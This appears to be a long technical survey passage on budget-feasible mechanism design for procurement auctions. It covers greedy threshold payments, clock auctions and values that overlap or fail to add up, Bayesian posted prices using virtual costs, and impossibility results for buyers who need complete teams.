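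The buyer can instead pay each winner its threshold, since the greedy rule is monotone. A winner who lowers its bid still wins, because it moves to an earlier place, where it adds at least as much value to a total that is no larger. Singer computes a seller's threshold by putting the other sellers in greedy order and finding, for each place in that order, the highest bid with which the seller would get the place and pass the test. The threshold is the highest of these bids. For the radio station, these bids are 41.67 for first place, 57.14 for second and 40 for third, so its payment is 57.14. The magazine's threshold is 50. The payments total 107.14, which exceeds the budget of 100.

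The buyer also needs some protection against missing one very valuable item, as it did when values added up. Taking the better of the greedy set and the best single item does not provide it. Suppose a podcast reaches 50 thousand people, and a newsletter costing 30 reaches 40 thousand, of whom 20 thousand also listen to the podcast. A television spot reaches 60 thousand other people and costs the whole budget of 100.

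- If the podcast bids 40, the newsletter comes first. The podcast adds 30 thousand people and passes the test, since its share is 43. The two reach 70 thousand, more than television, so the podcast wins.
- If the podcast bids 20, it comes first. The newsletter now adds 20 thousand, and its share of 29 is below its cost. The greedy set reaches only 50 thousand people, so the buyer takes the television spot.

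The podcast loses by lowering its bid, so no payments can make this rule truthful.

### Half the budget and a coin toss

Chen and colleagues solved both problems with a short mechanism:

1. Discard every seller whose cost exceeds B.
2. With probability 2/5, buy only the most valuable single item and pay B for it.
3. With probability 3/5, run the greedy rule as if the budget were B/2, and pay the winners their thresholds.

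No bid affects the coin toss, so a seller can't change which of the two options the buyer uses. In the first example, the greedy rule now accepts only the radio station, because the magazine's share of the smaller budget is 25. The station's threshold is 41.67. The buyer reaches 50,000 people whichever way the coin lands, half of what it could reach if it knew the costs.

Using half the budget in the test keeps total payments within the full budget. Let S be the greedy set, and let m_j be the value that seller j added when it joined. Chen and colleagues proved that j's threshold is at most B · m_j/v(S). The values m_j add up to v(S), so the payments add up to at most B. To prove the bound on j's threshold, they assume that j wins with a bid above B · m_j/v(S), joining after some set R of other sellers.

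1. Seller j joins no earlier than it did with its original bid, so it adds at most m_j. To pass the test on half the budget with such a high bid, R and j together must be worth less than v(S)/2.
2. The other original winners could therefore still add more than v(S)/2. Together they cost at most B/2, because even the last of them added at least 2v(S)/B per unit of cost. At least one of them must still add more than v(S)/B per unit of cost.
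3. But j adds less than v(S)/B per unit of its bid. The buyer would have turned to the other seller before j, which is a contradiction.

With the full budget in the test, the original winners can cost up to B, and step 2 no longer works.

The factor is calculated much as it is for values that add up. Let v* again be the value of the best single item, and let V be the value of S together with the first seller to fail the test. Because the test uses half the budget, the sellers left out cost more than B/(2V) per unit of value they add. A buyer who knew the costs and continued down the list until it had spent B would therefore get less than 2V from them. Since V is at most v(S) + v*, S and these additional purchases would together be worth less than 3v(S) + 2v*. By a standard result about greedy selection, their combined value is at least a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best value, provided the buyer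 can take part of the last item. Chen and colleagues' mechanism has an expected value of (3v(S) + 2v*)/5, so its factor is 5e/(e − 1), or about 7.91.

Singer's original mechanism uses the same ideas and has a factor of about 118. It sets aside the most valuable seller and everyone whose cost exceeds half the budget. It starts the greedy set with the most valuable remaining seller, then applies the test with about 6 percent of the budget. Finally, it flips a fair coin to choose between that set and the single most valuable item. Singer could show only that a threshold is at most about 8.3 times a seller's proportional share, so the test had to use a small budget to keep the payments within the full one. Chen and colleagues' tighter bound on the thresholds let them use half the budget and drop the special treatment of expensive sellers.

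They also removed the coin toss. As with values that add up, the buyer chooses between the two options by comparing v* with the best value it could get without the most valuable seller. This gives an approximation factor of 8.34, but finding the exact best value can take exponential time, and using a greedy estimate instead would break monotonicity again.

### A clock auction for overlapping items

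For a decade, nobody knew of a deterministic, polynomial-time mechanism with a constant-factor approximation for submodular values. *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* (Balkanski, Garimidi and colleagues, 2021) presented the first one, which does not need sealed bids. The buyer starts with a low target for total value and raises it as long as there are sellers who can meet it. The prices offered to sellers fall as the target rises.

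1. Every seller's opening price is B. Set aside the seller with the most valuable item, and let the target be the value of that item.
2. Double the target and start a new, empty group. Among the sellers who are neither in the new group nor set aside, approach the one who would add the most to the new group. Offer it that marginal value times B/target, or its previous price if that is lower. If it accepts, it joins the group. If it refuses, it leaves the auction for good.
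3. When the group reaches the target, set it aside in place of the old one, whose members become available again. Then return to step 2.
4. Stop when every remaining seller is either in the group set aside or in the current group.

Suppose five channels, A to E, each reach 10 thousand people, and D and E share 5 thousand of those people. The channels' costs are 10, 20, 30, 15 and 20, and the budget is 100. The auction first sets A aside with a target of 10.

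| Target | Price per thousand people added | Offers | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | B 50, C 50 | Both accept and reach the target |
| 40 | 2.50 | A 25, D 25, E 12.50 | A and D accept, E leaves |

E would have accepted 25, but it adds only 5 thousand people once D has joined. Every remaining seller is now in one of two groups, B and C or A and D, so the prices stop falling.

The buyer then chooses either the group it set aside or the current group plus as many members of the set-aside group as the leftover money can buy, in the order they joined. A and D together cost 50, which leaves 50 for B. These three reach 30 thousand people, against 20 thousand for B and C, so the buyer takes them and spends exactly 100. If it had known the costs, it could have bought all five channels for 95 and reached 45 thousand.

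Each price in a group is at most the seller's marginal value times B/target, so the prices add up to at most B times the group's value divided by the target. Before the last member joined, the group's value was below the target, so the prices came to less than B and only the last member can push the total over. To stay within B if this happens in the group set aside, the buyer drops that member and offers it a place in the current group at a price that may be lower. From the current group, the buyer takes members in the order they joined until the money runs out.

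A seller can see that it should be honest without having to trust a calculation. If it leaves while the price still covers its cost, it gets nothing, whereas staying gets it either nothing or a profit. The best result of leaving early is therefore no better than the worst result of staying. The same comparison shows that it should leave once the price falls below its cost. Li introduced this stronger form of truthfulness, called *obvious strategyproofness*.

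The clock format also removes the difficulty with taking the better of two sets, because the buyer chooses after prices are final and nobody can change a bid. Balkanski and colleagues point out that the buyer can use any method to pick a set that fits the budget at these prices, without giving sellers a reason to act differently.

The auction's factor is 4.75. A rough version of the argument, which ignores the dropped member and assumes that the budget covers the current group, gives a factor of 5. The best affordable set consists of members of the last two groups and sellers who left.

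- Sellers who left in the last round cost more than B/T per unit of value they would have added. If they fit into the budget together, they add less than T.
- Sellers who left earlier may be worth more, because some of the groups that overlapped with them have since broken up. Those groups were worth at most about T/4 + T/8 + …, which is less than T/2.

The sellers who left can therefore add at most 1.5T. The group set aside is worth at least T/2, so if the buyer ends up with a value of x, T is at most 2x, and the sellers who left add at most 3x. The two groups are worth at most x each, so the best value is at most 2x + 3x = 5x. Spending the leftover money lowers the factor from 5 to 4.75. Balkanski and colleagues also found values for which the auction comes arbitrarily close to a factor of 4.5, so a better analysis of the same auction could not prove a factor below 4.5.

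### When an extra item does harm

So far, adding an item has never lowered the total value. It could, for example, if people get annoyed when they see the same advertisement twice. The value function can then still be submodular, but it is no longer *monotone*, and a greedy set may contain items that make anything the buyer adds next lower the total value.

The usual remedy is to build two groups, G and H, that share no seller. Let O be the best set the buyer could afford. Submodularity implies that

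v(O ∪ G) + v(O ∪ H) ≥ v(O) + v(O ∪ G ∪ H) ≥ v(O).

Therefore, combining O with at least one of the groups gives a set worth at least half as much as O. Balkanski and colleagues run their clock auction with two groups in each round and offer each seller a place in the group to which it adds more value. Their mechanism is deterministic and has a factor of 64, while the best previous randomized mechanism had a factor of 505.

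Cui and colleagues lowered the deterministic factor to 12 + 4√3, about 18.9. Their clock auction goes through the sellers in turn and admits each one that accepts a price based on its marginal value. Because it doesn't search for the seller who adds the most at each step, its running time also falls from the order of n² log n steps to n log n. They also cite a 2025 randomized mechanism by Han and colleagues that obtains at least 0.0856 of the best value, a factor of about 11.7.

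### Values that are not submodular

Some limit on the values is necessary. In Singer's example, a buyer wants bottles of wine and a corkscrew, and the bottles are worthless without the corkscrew. A mechanism with a finite approximation factor must buy the corkscrew whenever its cost is within the budget. The threshold payment for the corkscrew is therefore the whole budget, which leaves no money for wine.

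Researchers have therefore looked at wider classes in which items may overlap in value but never depend on each other in this way. The widest is *subadditive* values, for which two sets together are worth at most the sum of their separate values. The class of *XOS* values lies between the submodular and subadditive classes. An XOS value is the highest of several totals, each with its own fixed list of item values. Suppose a buyer will use its purchases for only one of two projects. Items a and b are worth 1 each to the first project, and item c is worth 1.5 to the second. Adding a to c alone gains nothing, but adding a to b and c raises the value from 1.5 to 2. Item a adds more when the buyer already has more, so the value is not submodular.

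*Budget Feasible Mechanism Design* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2012) gives a constant-factor mechanism for XOS values. The buyer tosses a coin for each seller to put about half of them in a test group, whose members cannot win. It finds the most value it could buy from the test group with its budget B, then divides that value by 8B to get t, a minimum value per unit of cost. Among the other sellers, it finds the set S with the largest v(S) − t · c(S). It then fixes the list of item values that gives S its value and runs a mechanism for items whose values add up. Jalaly and Tardos (2017), in *Simple and Efficient Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Monotone Submodular Valuations*, report that the factor is 768.

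How fast such a mechanism can run depends on how the buyer can learn its own values, since a list of the values of all sets would be far too long. With a *value query*, the buyer learns the value of one set. Singer proved that, for XOS values, any algorithm that uses only value queries needs exponentially many of them to guarantee a factor much better than √n, even when all costs are public. With a *demand query*, the buyer names a price for every item and learns which set has the highest value minus total price. Bei and colleagues' mechanism uses demand queries but may still take exponential time. Later mechanisms are fast and guarantee a constant factor, but they require somewhat more powerful queries.

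For subadditive values, Bei and colleagues gave a fast mechanism whose factor grows as log n/log log n. They later proved that a constant-factor mechanism exists, but without a guarantee that it runs fast. *An O(log log n)-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations* (Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy, 2025) presents the central idea as a game. The buyer makes an offer for each item in a set S, with the offers totaling at most B, and an opponent picks costs for the items in S that also total at most B. The buyer gets each item whose offer is at least its cost.

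Suppose the buyer knows the probabilities with which the opponent picks its costs, and draws its offers independently with the same probabilities. Every item in S has an offer at least as high as its cost or a cost at least as high as its offer, so these two groups together make up S. Their values add up to at least v(S), and by symmetry they have the same expected value. The buyer gets the first group, so it expects at least half of v(S). Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that some random way of making offers obtains at least half of v(S) on average, whatever the costs are.

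Finding these probabilities means solving an exponentially large problem. Neogi and colleagues replace it with one that demand queries can solve quickly. The buyer picks a random part of S, chosen so that no single item is likely to be in it, and concentrates the whole budget there. The opponent doesn't know which part the buyer will pick, so it has to spread its costs over all of S. The resulting factor is at most a fixed multiple of log log n. For a million sellers, log n/log log n and log log n are both below 6 before any fixed multiple is applied. The result narrows a theoretical gap but doesn't establish how much value a buyer can expect.

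The table separates the factors that polynomial-time mechanisms achieve from those known to be possible with more computing time. For monotone submodular values, the polynomial-time factors come from Han and colleagues' 2023 clock auctions, which Charalampopoulos and colleagues listed in 2026 as the best known.

| Buyer's value | Running time | Deterministic factor | Randomized factor |
|---|---|---|---|
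| Submodular, monotone | Polynomial | 4.45 (Han and colleagues) | 4.3 (Han and colleagues) |
| Submodular, monotone | May be exponential | 4.56 (Jalaly and Tardos) | 4 (Jalaly and Tardos) |
| Submodular, not monotone | Polynomial | 18.9 (Cui and colleagues) | 11.7 (Han and colleagues) |
| XOS | May be exponential | – | 768 (Bei and colleagues) |
| Subadditive | Polynomial with demand queries | Multiple of log n/log log n (Balkanski and colleagues) | Multiple of log log n (Neogi and colleagues) |
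| Subadditive | Exponential | – | A constant |

Jalaly and Tardos's factors of 4.56 and 4 require the buyer to find the most valuable affordable set exactly. Even when costs are public, no fast method using value queries can be expected to guarantee a factor better than e/(e − 1), about 1.58. When every seller is small compared with the budget, Jalaly and Tardos have a deterministic mechanism with a factor of about 2.58.

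Nobody has shown that overlap makes the problem harder. Even for subadditive values, the strongest known lower bounds on the approximation ratio are those for additive values, which are 2 for randomized mechanisms and about 2.41 for deterministic ones.

### Sellers who arrive one at a time

A buyer who must make each seller a single offer on arrival can again offer the marginal value times B/t, where t is a guess at the best attainable value. Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and colleagues proved in *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (2025) that a buyer who fixes t before the first offer can lose a factor that grows as log n. Their mechanism was the first of this kind with a constant factor for monotone submodular values. It tests a guess on a random batch of sellers and lowers the guess if the batch yields too little value.

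*Repeated Descent*, the later paper that lowered this factor to 1,046, also has a mechanism for values that are not monotone, in which the buyer skips some sellers at random. That mechanism's factor is 181,000, so the result mainly shows that a constant factor is possible.

For XOS values, Charalampopoulos and colleagues proved that no mechanism can guarantee a constant fraction of the best achievable value when sellers arrive one at a time. Suppose a buyer will carry out only one of many projects, each with its own group of workers. Only a few workers in each group turn out to be useful, and the buyer can afford to hire as many workers as one group contains. A buyer who sees everyone first can pick the project with the most useful workers, but one who must decide on each worker immediately has to spend money before knowing which project that is.

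### Sellers with several items

Comparing a mechanism with a buyer who knows all the costs is no longer useful when one seller owns several items. Suppose the only seller has an item x worth 1 and an item y worth 1,000, and the budget is 100. If x costs 100 and y costs more than 100, a deterministic mechanism that guarantees any positive fraction of the informed buyer's value must buy x, so it must be willing to pay 100 for it. Now suppose x costs nothing and y costs 1. The seller can still pretend that y is too expensive, sell x for 100 and make a profit of 100. To make the seller sell y, the buyer would have to pay at least 101, which is over the budget. The buyer therefore gets a value of 1, while a buyer who knew the costs would get 1,001.

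*Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* therefore proposes a different benchmark. It scores each set of items that the budget could cover by the value left after removing the items of the seller whose loss would reduce that value most. The benchmark is the highest score. In the example it is zero, because there is only one seller. If no seller provides more than a tenth of the best set's value, the benchmark is at least nine tenths of that value. The paper gives mechanisms that achieve a constant fraction of this benchmark for XOS values, even if a seller's cost for several items is not the sum of their separate costs.

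### Welfare as the goal

A buyer may care about social welfare instead of value alone. Eden and colleagues' mechanism for this goal covers items whose values add up. Cui and colleagues treat submodular values with a fixed budget, and their guarantee takes a weaker form. For monotone values, up to a small error, the mechanism's welfare is at least

0.0877 · v(O) − c(O),

where O is the set with the highest welfare. If O is worth 1,000 and costs 50, the mechanism guarantees a welfare of about 38. If O costs 90, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing useful, although the best welfare is 910. For values that are not monotone, 0.0328 replaces 0.0877. Cui and colleagues settle for this form because no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best welfare, even with public costs.

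Their auction is a descending clock with a rising threshold ρ. It offers each seller

marginal value / (β + ρ/B),

where β is a fixed number above 1. The buyer therefore never pays more than 1/β of the value it gets, and cannot make a loss. The same formula protects the budget. If a group has total prices P, it is worth at least (β + ρ/B) · P. The auction stops adding sellers to a group before the group's value minus its prices exceeds ρ. Combining the two conditions gives (β − 1 + ρ/B) · P ≤ ρ, so P is less than B.

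### Paying without bids

Asking for bids or running a clock may be impractical on a platform with thousands of contributors. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform that announces a payment rule and lets people decide whether to take part. Examples include a video site that pays creators, or a project that pays for datasets or for help in training a shared AI model. Each participant i in a set S receives

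B · (v(S) − v(S without i)) / v(S).

With monotone submodular values, the marginal values of all participants add up to at most v(S), so the payments fit the budget.

This mechanism is not truthful, since a person's best choice depends on who else joins. But if every cost is below the budget, there is always a stable outcome, in which nobody wants to change their decision. If no cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, every stable outcome gives the platform at least 1/2.11 of the best value it could get with known costs. The factor of 2.11 approaches 2 as costs shrink relative to the budget, and no deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee a factor below 2. Splitting the budget according to the *Shapley value*, a standard way to share a joint gain that averages each person's marginal value over all orders of joining, can leave no stable outcome.

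## Using what the buyer knows about likely costs

The guarantees so far hold whatever the sellers' costs are. But a buyer who has dealt with the same market for years usually has some idea of which costs are likely. Economists often even assume that the buyer knows the probability distribution of each seller's cost. The buyer can then aim for the lowest average payment and accept overpaying badly in rare cases.

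### Virtual cost

Suppose a seller's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An offer of 0.5 succeeds half the time, so the buyer pays 0.25 on average. An offer of 0.6 succeeds 60 percent of the time, so the buyer pays 0.36 on average. The higher offer adds 0.1 to the chance of a sale and 0.11 to the average payment. The additional sales account for 0.06 of that increase, and the other 0.05 is extra money for a seller who would have accepted 0.5.

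In general, let F(c) be the probability that the cost is at most c, and f(c) the density, the rate at which this probability grows at c. If the buyer raises an offer slightly above c, it pays about c for each additional sale, and it also pays the increase to every seller with a lower cost. The total per additional sale is the *virtual cost*

φ(c) = c + F(c)/f(c).

For a cost spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(c) = c and f(c) = 1, so the virtual cost is 2c. This matches the example, where additional sales cost 1.1 each, twice the midpoint between 0.5 and 0.6.

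Roger Myerson's 1981 theory of optimal auctions implies that a truthful auction's average payment equals the average total virtual cost of the winners, provided that losers are paid nothing and sellers with the highest possible cost make no profit. A buyer who wants to pay as little as possible on average should therefore hire the sellers with the lowest total virtual cost.

### The cheapest path auction on average

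Elkind and colleagues, who proved the worst-case bound for truthful path auctions, also applied this idea to buying a path. Their auction picks the path with the lowest total virtual cost and pays each winner its threshold. The sellers' costs must be independent, and each virtual cost must rise with the actual cost, a condition called *regularity*. The selection rule is then monotone, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. No other auction has a lower average payment, even among those in which honest bidding is best only if the other sellers also bid honestly.

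Suppose route P has two links with costs between 0 and 1, and route Q has one link with a cost between 1 and 2, with all values in each range equally likely. A link with cost c has a virtual cost of 2c if it is on P and c + (c − 1) = 2c − 1 if it is on Q. The buyer therefore takes P only if P is cheaper than Q by at least 0.5.

| Costs on P | Cost of Q | VCG | Optimal auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 1.5 | Takes P, pays 2.3 | Takes P, pays 1.3 |
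| 0.5 and 0.6 | 1.2 | Takes P, pays 1.3 | Takes Q, pays 1.6 |

In the second row the buyer takes the more expensive route and pays more than under VCG. In return, it pays much less whenever P is far cheaper than Q. On average it pays 1.59, compared with 2.08 under VCG. The buyer could get more than half of this saving by keeping VCG and refusing bids above 1 for links on P, since it knows that none of them costs more than that. This would lower VCG's average payment to 1.75.

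### How much the buyer saves on long routes

Elkind and colleagues compared the two auctions on a network of two separate routes with n links each, with link costs drawn independently from the same distribution. The average cost of a route grows in proportion to n, but the typical difference between the two routes grows only as √n. VCG pays each of the n winners its cost plus this difference, so the total excess grows as n√n, and the buyer pays on the order of √n times the true cost. This result holds for any fixed distribution with a finite variance.

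If each link's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the optimal auction is VCG with a ban on bids above 1. With 100 links on each route, the cheaper route costs about 48 on average and the other costs about 3.3 more. VCG pays about 374, while the optimal auction never pays more than 100. Even so, it overpays by at least a quarter of the route's average cost, however long the routes are.

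The buyer still saves when costs have no upper limit. Suppose costs follow an *exponential* distribution with an average of 1, so a cost exceeds c with probability e^(−c). The virtual cost is then e^c + c − 1. Suppose also that a route of ten links costing 1 each competes with a route of ten links costing 2 each. Under VCG, each winner could have bid up to 11 and still won, so the buyer pays 110. In the optimal auction, a bid of 11 would have a virtual cost of about 60,000, while the whole losing route has a virtual cost of about 84. Each winner's threshold is about 4, and the buyer pays about 40.

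For this distribution, Elkind and colleagues proved that the average excess per winner grows no faster than log n, so the optimal auction pays at most a logarithmic factor more than the true cost. They found the same pattern in simulations of routes with 2 to 512 links, both for exponential costs and for costs that follow half of a bell curve.

The worst-case bound still applies, so for some costs the optimal auction overpays as badly as VCG. If nine links on the losing route cost 1 and the tenth costs 11, each winner's threshold is 11 again and the buyer pays 110. But a given link has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of costing 11 or more.

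These savings are for two long routes that share no links. Karger and Nikolova measured a much smaller excess under VCG on networks with many detours of nearly equal cost, so the buyer has less to gain there.

### A budget that holds on average

Virtual costs also help a buyer with a budget. A *soft* budget limits only average spending, while a *hard* budget can never be exceeded. In *How to allocate Research (and other) Subsidies*, Ensthaler and Giebe (2011) found the best mechanism for a soft budget when the buyer's value for a set of items is the sum of its values for each item.

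Ensthaler and Giebe wanted to explain how public agencies fund research. Experts score the proposals, and the agency then makes simultaneous take-it-or-leave-it offers, without asking the applicants to compete on price. Ensthaler and Giebe proved that such offers are optimal when the cost distributions are regular and the budget is soft, meaning that it limits only average spending. With a soft budget, the agency doesn't need one applicant's bid to decide how much it can offer another. It only has to divide its average spending among the applicants, and it does this best when the ratio of value to virtual cost at the offered price is the same for everyone, apart from applicants who are certain to accept or who get no offer.

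In one example, two sellers have items of equal value, each seller's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the budget is 1. The buyer offers each seller 1/√2, or about 0.71. Each accepts about 71 percent of the time, so average spending is exactly 1. But half the time both accept, and the buyer has to pay about 1.41.

The buyer can avoid this by adjusting each seller's payment according to what the other seller does, so that the total is always 1. If both sell, each receives 0.5, even if its cost is 0.7. If only one sells, it receives 1.21 and the other pays 0.21. Because a seller can lose money, the adjustment gives up voluntary participation, as Ensthaler and Giebe acknowledge.

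### A budget that holds every time

*Bayesian Budget Feasibility with Posted Pricing* (Balkanski and Hartline, 2015) keeps both the hard budget and voluntary participation. The buyer calculates the soft-budget prices and offers them to the sellers one at a time, starting with the seller who offers the most value per dollar, until the money runs out.

Suppose 400 sellers have items of equal value, each cost is again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the budget is 100. The soft-budget price is √(100/400) = 0.5, which about 200 sellers accept. With a hard budget, the buyer loses a little value because it sometimes runs out of money and sometimes has some left over. If the budget covers at least k sellers at the highest price offered, and the distributions are regular, the mechanism obtains at least

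(1 − 1/√(2πk)) · (1 − 1/k)

of the value of the best soft-budget mechanism. Here k is 200, so the factor is at most 1.03. For k = 10 it is 1.27, and for k = 1 the formula guarantees nothing.

This benchmark is lower than the one for mechanisms designed without any knowledge of costs, because the best soft-budget mechanism also has to get sellers to report their costs honestly. A buyer who knew each of the 400 costs could buy about 283 items. The drop from 283 to 200 comes from not knowing the individual costs, and using simple posted prices adds very little to it.

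The method also works when items overlap in value and the sellers arrive in any order. In that case, the buyer sets prices for a slightly smaller budget, so the real budget rarely runs out. In markets with many small sellers, the factor approaches 1.58, or 2.5 if the buyer must use a fast method to find the prices.

Jarman and Meisner (2017), in *Ex-Post Optimal Knapsack Procurement*, looked for the exact optimum among deterministic truthful mechanisms under a hard budget. If all sellers' items have the same value and their costs have the same distribution, the best mechanism is the proportional share rule with a price ceiling, set at the cost where the virtual cost equals the item's value. The rule needs the ceiling only because their buyer cares about leftover money. Without that concern, the buyer does not need to know the distribution.

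Knowing the likely costs matters more when sellers differ. In one of their examples, the budget is 1, project A is worth 5, project B is worth 4.5, and each cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best mechanism buys both projects, at 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B, if their costs are at or below these prices. If A costs 0.6 and B costs 0.4, it buys only B, even though A's value exceeds its virtual cost by 3.8 and B's by only 3.7.

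The budget makes this choice necessary. If A could win with a bid of 0.6 against a bid of 0.4, the buyer would have to pay A at least 0.6 whenever A won against that bid. If A's cost were 0.5, the buyer would then owe 0.6 to A and 0.47 to B, a total of 1.07, which exceeds the budget of 1. The buyer could always choose the better project by lowering B's price to 0.375 and raising A's to 0.625, but it would then buy both projects less often. A descending clock auction can carry out the best mechanism if B's price pauses at 0.47 while A's falls from 0.72 to 0.53. Jarman and Meisner found no simple general solution for more than two sellers who differ from one another.

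### When leftover money is worth something

Eden and colleagues object to treating unspent money as worthless, but their objection does not apply to every buyer. Ensthaler and Giebe point out that managers at public agencies will fund another project as long as they can afford it, and may lose part of next year's budget if they do not spend this year's. But a company whose purchases bring in revenue cares about its profit, called the *buyer's surplus*, which is the value of what it buys minus what it pays.

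In the earlier example of a single seller with an item worth 10, no fixed offer guarantees the buyer any share of the surplus that a buyer who knew the cost would get. Random offers do not solve the problem. Suppose the buyer picks an offer at random between 0 and 10. If the cost is 5, the buyer's average surplus is 1.25, a quarter of what an informed buyer would get. The share falls to 5 percent if the cost is 9 and to 0.5 percent if it is 9.9.

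Other ways of randomizing fail too. The buyer profits only if the offer is at least the cost and below 10. The probability of such an offer shrinks to zero as the cost approaches 10, and the buyer's expected profit is at most that fraction of the informed buyer's surplus.

A buyer who knows the distribution of costs can do much better on average. If the cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the best offer is 5, the cost at which the virtual cost equals the item's value. The average surplus is then 2.5, half of what a buyer who knew the actual cost would get.

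By the same calculation, the buyer can sometimes do better by leaving part of the budget unspent. Suppose the 400 sellers' items are worth 0.6 each to the buyer. At a price of 0.5, the buyer spends the whole budget of 100 and has an average surplus of 20. At 0.3, where the virtual cost equals the item's value of 0.6, the buyer gets about 120 items, spends about 36 and has an average surplus of 36.

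Eden and colleagues show that such posted prices are optimal for a soft budget. For a hard budget, the buyer first rules out prices above the budget and recalculates the rest. It then separates sellers whose prices are at least 42 percent of the budget from those with lower prices. If the expensive group provides more than about 53 percent of the expected surplus, the buyer makes offers only to that group, starting with the largest difference between value and price. Otherwise it makes offers only to the cheaper group, starting with the highest surplus per dollar.

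The division is necessary because one expensive purchase can use up most of the budget. But under the soft budget, an average of at most 2.39 expensive sellers would accept, so the first acceptance already gives the buyer a good part of the group's surplus. The mechanism is within a factor of just under 5 of the best truthful mechanism that always stays within the budget. If the budget covers many sellers at the posted prices, Eden and colleagues show that making offers in order of surplus per dollar does almost as well as the soft-budget optimum. They also found and repaired a gap in Balkanski and Hartline's proof, and the main result still holds.

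A buyer who aims for social welfare does not need to know the distributions. If the buyer offers 10 for the item worth 10, the buyer makes no profit, but the sale takes place whenever the seller's cost is below 10. For many sellers and a hard budget, Eden and colleagues adapted a mechanism from Chen and colleagues that has a factor of 2 + √2 and uses only the bids. It first discards sellers whose cost exceeds their value or the budget.

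No deterministic mechanism can bring this factor below 1 + √2. If the items are worth far more than the budget, costs hardly affect welfare, so the lower bound for value also applies to welfare.

### When the buyer is wrong about the costs

If the buyer is wrong about the distribution of costs, sellers still do best to accept any offer above their cost, and the buyer still stops when the money runs out, but the buyer bears the whole loss from the mistake. Suppose it expects costs between 0 and 1 in the market with 400 sellers and a budget of 100, and therefore offers 0.5. The table compares this offer with the proportional share rule, which uses only the bids.

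| Actual range of costs | Items bought at a price of 0.5 | Items bought under the proportional share rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | About 200 | About 200 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 200 | About 282 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | About 123 |

Even when the buyer is right, its knowledge adds nothing here, because the sellers are alike and the buyer can learn the distribution from their many bids anyway. Knowledge helps when the buyer can tell sellers apart. In the earlier market, with 100 sellers whose cost is 0 and 100 whose cost is 1, the proportional share rule buys 100 items for a total of 100. A buyer who knew which group each seller was in could pay the first group almost nothing and buy nearly all 200 items.

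When the buyer needs a path, setting the limit on bids too low can leave it with no route at all. On two routes of 100 links each, banning bids above 1 cut the payment from about 374 to at most 100. But if each link has a 2 percent chance of costing more than 1, there is about a 75 percent chance that both routes contain at least one such link. The buyer could then accept higher bids, but sellers who expected that would have a reason to bid high.

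Assuming that the buyer knows the distribution of each seller's cost is reasonable, according to Ensthaler and Giebe, when the same sellers compete repeatedly. For other cases, they recommend a descending clock auction that gradually lowers a single price per unit of quality, much like the proportional share rule. Repeated dealings give the buyer data on costs, but a seller who expects its bids to influence next year's offers has a reason to exaggerate its cost. Eden and colleagues leave open how many past costs a buyer would have to observe to set good prices, and whether it could use this data without first estimating the distributions.

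## Minimum payment or fixed budget: what each gives up

Mechanisms with a fixed budget work best when each item is useful on its own. In Singer's example of wine and a corkscrew, the bottles are worthless without the corkscrew, so a mechanism with any guarantee has to pay the whole budget for the corkscrew, even if the seller's cost is almost zero.

### A team in which everyone is indispensable

When a buyer needs a complete team, we can value a complete team at 1 and anything less at 0. Singer proved that if every possible team has more than one member, no budget-feasible mechanism has a finite approximation factor for this problem. A finite factor here would only require that the buyer gets a complete team whenever the sellers' costs for some team fit within the budget.

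Take a team S of k sellers, none of them superfluous, and compare two lists of bids.

1. Each member of S bids a small amount ε, less than B/k, and everyone else bids B. Any other team includes an outsider who bids B and at least one more seller, so it costs more than B. The mechanism must hire S.
2. One member of S raises its bid to B − (k − 1)ε. The team now costs exactly B and is still the only one within the budget, so the mechanism must hire it again.

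The member who raised its bid therefore has a threshold of at least B − (k − 1)ε on the first list. The same holds for every other member, so the buyer owes at least

k(B − (k − 1)ε),

which is more than B because ε is less than B/k. With a budget of 100 and a team of three who each cost 1, the buyer would owe each of them at least 98, or 294 in all.

The proof also covers jobs that a single seller could do alone, such as Cai's example, if the outsiders bid more than B. The conflict disappears only when no team needs more than one member. A buyer who needs one contractor can run Vickrey's auction and refuse bids above B. The buyer then never pays more than B and hires someone whenever any contractor can do the job for B or less.

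Randomizing the mechanism does not help either. In Chen and colleagues' example of two items whose costs add up to a budget of 100, a randomized mechanism buys both with probability at most 1/99 for some split of the costs. If the items are valued separately, the buyer still gets half the value. But if they are the two links of a route, one link alone is worth nothing, so the approximation factor is at least 99 and grows without limit as the splits become finer.

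The theorem applies even to spanning trees, where VCG pays exactly the fair benchmark. Suppose ten free links and a spare link that costs 20 form a ring. VCG pays each of the ten owners 20, for a total of 200. A first-price auction would cost just as much, so a buyer with a budget of 100 could not afford either.

Singer calls frugality and budget feasibility complementary. A frugal mechanism always completes the job and limits how far the payment exceeds the fair benchmark, but the benchmark itself can be arbitrarily large. If a route of ten free links competes with a single link that costs 1,000, VCG pays 10,000 and the square-root mechanism pays about 3,160. A budget-feasible mechanism with a budget of 500 would never pay more than 500, but it cannot guarantee a route, even though the cheapest one costs nothing.

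### Completing the job when it is cheap enough

Karlin and colleagues had already suggested a compromise in 2005. The buyer would promise to complete the job within a budget B only if some team costs at most αB, where α is less than 1. For paths, they thought cost-sharing techniques might achieve an α proportional to 1/log k, where k is the number of links on the cheapest path, and they conjectured that no larger α was possible.

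No later paper appears to have taken up the proposal directly, but Singer's argument answers most of it. Suppose the k links of one route cost almost nothing and every other link costs more than B. Any one of the k owners could raise its bid to almost αB, and the route would still cost at most αB, so the buyer would have to take it. Each owner's threshold is therefore at least about αB, and the buyer owes about kαB. This fits the budget only if

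α ≤ 1/k.

So the conjecture is true, but no truthful mechanism can achieve the hoped-for 1/log k. With a budget of 1,000 and a route of 100 links, the buyer can promise to complete the job only if the route costs at most 10. A guarantee of 1/log k would raise that limit to about 217 (1,000/log 100). Promising completion only with some probability q doesn't help much, because the same calculation then gives α ≤ 1/(qk).

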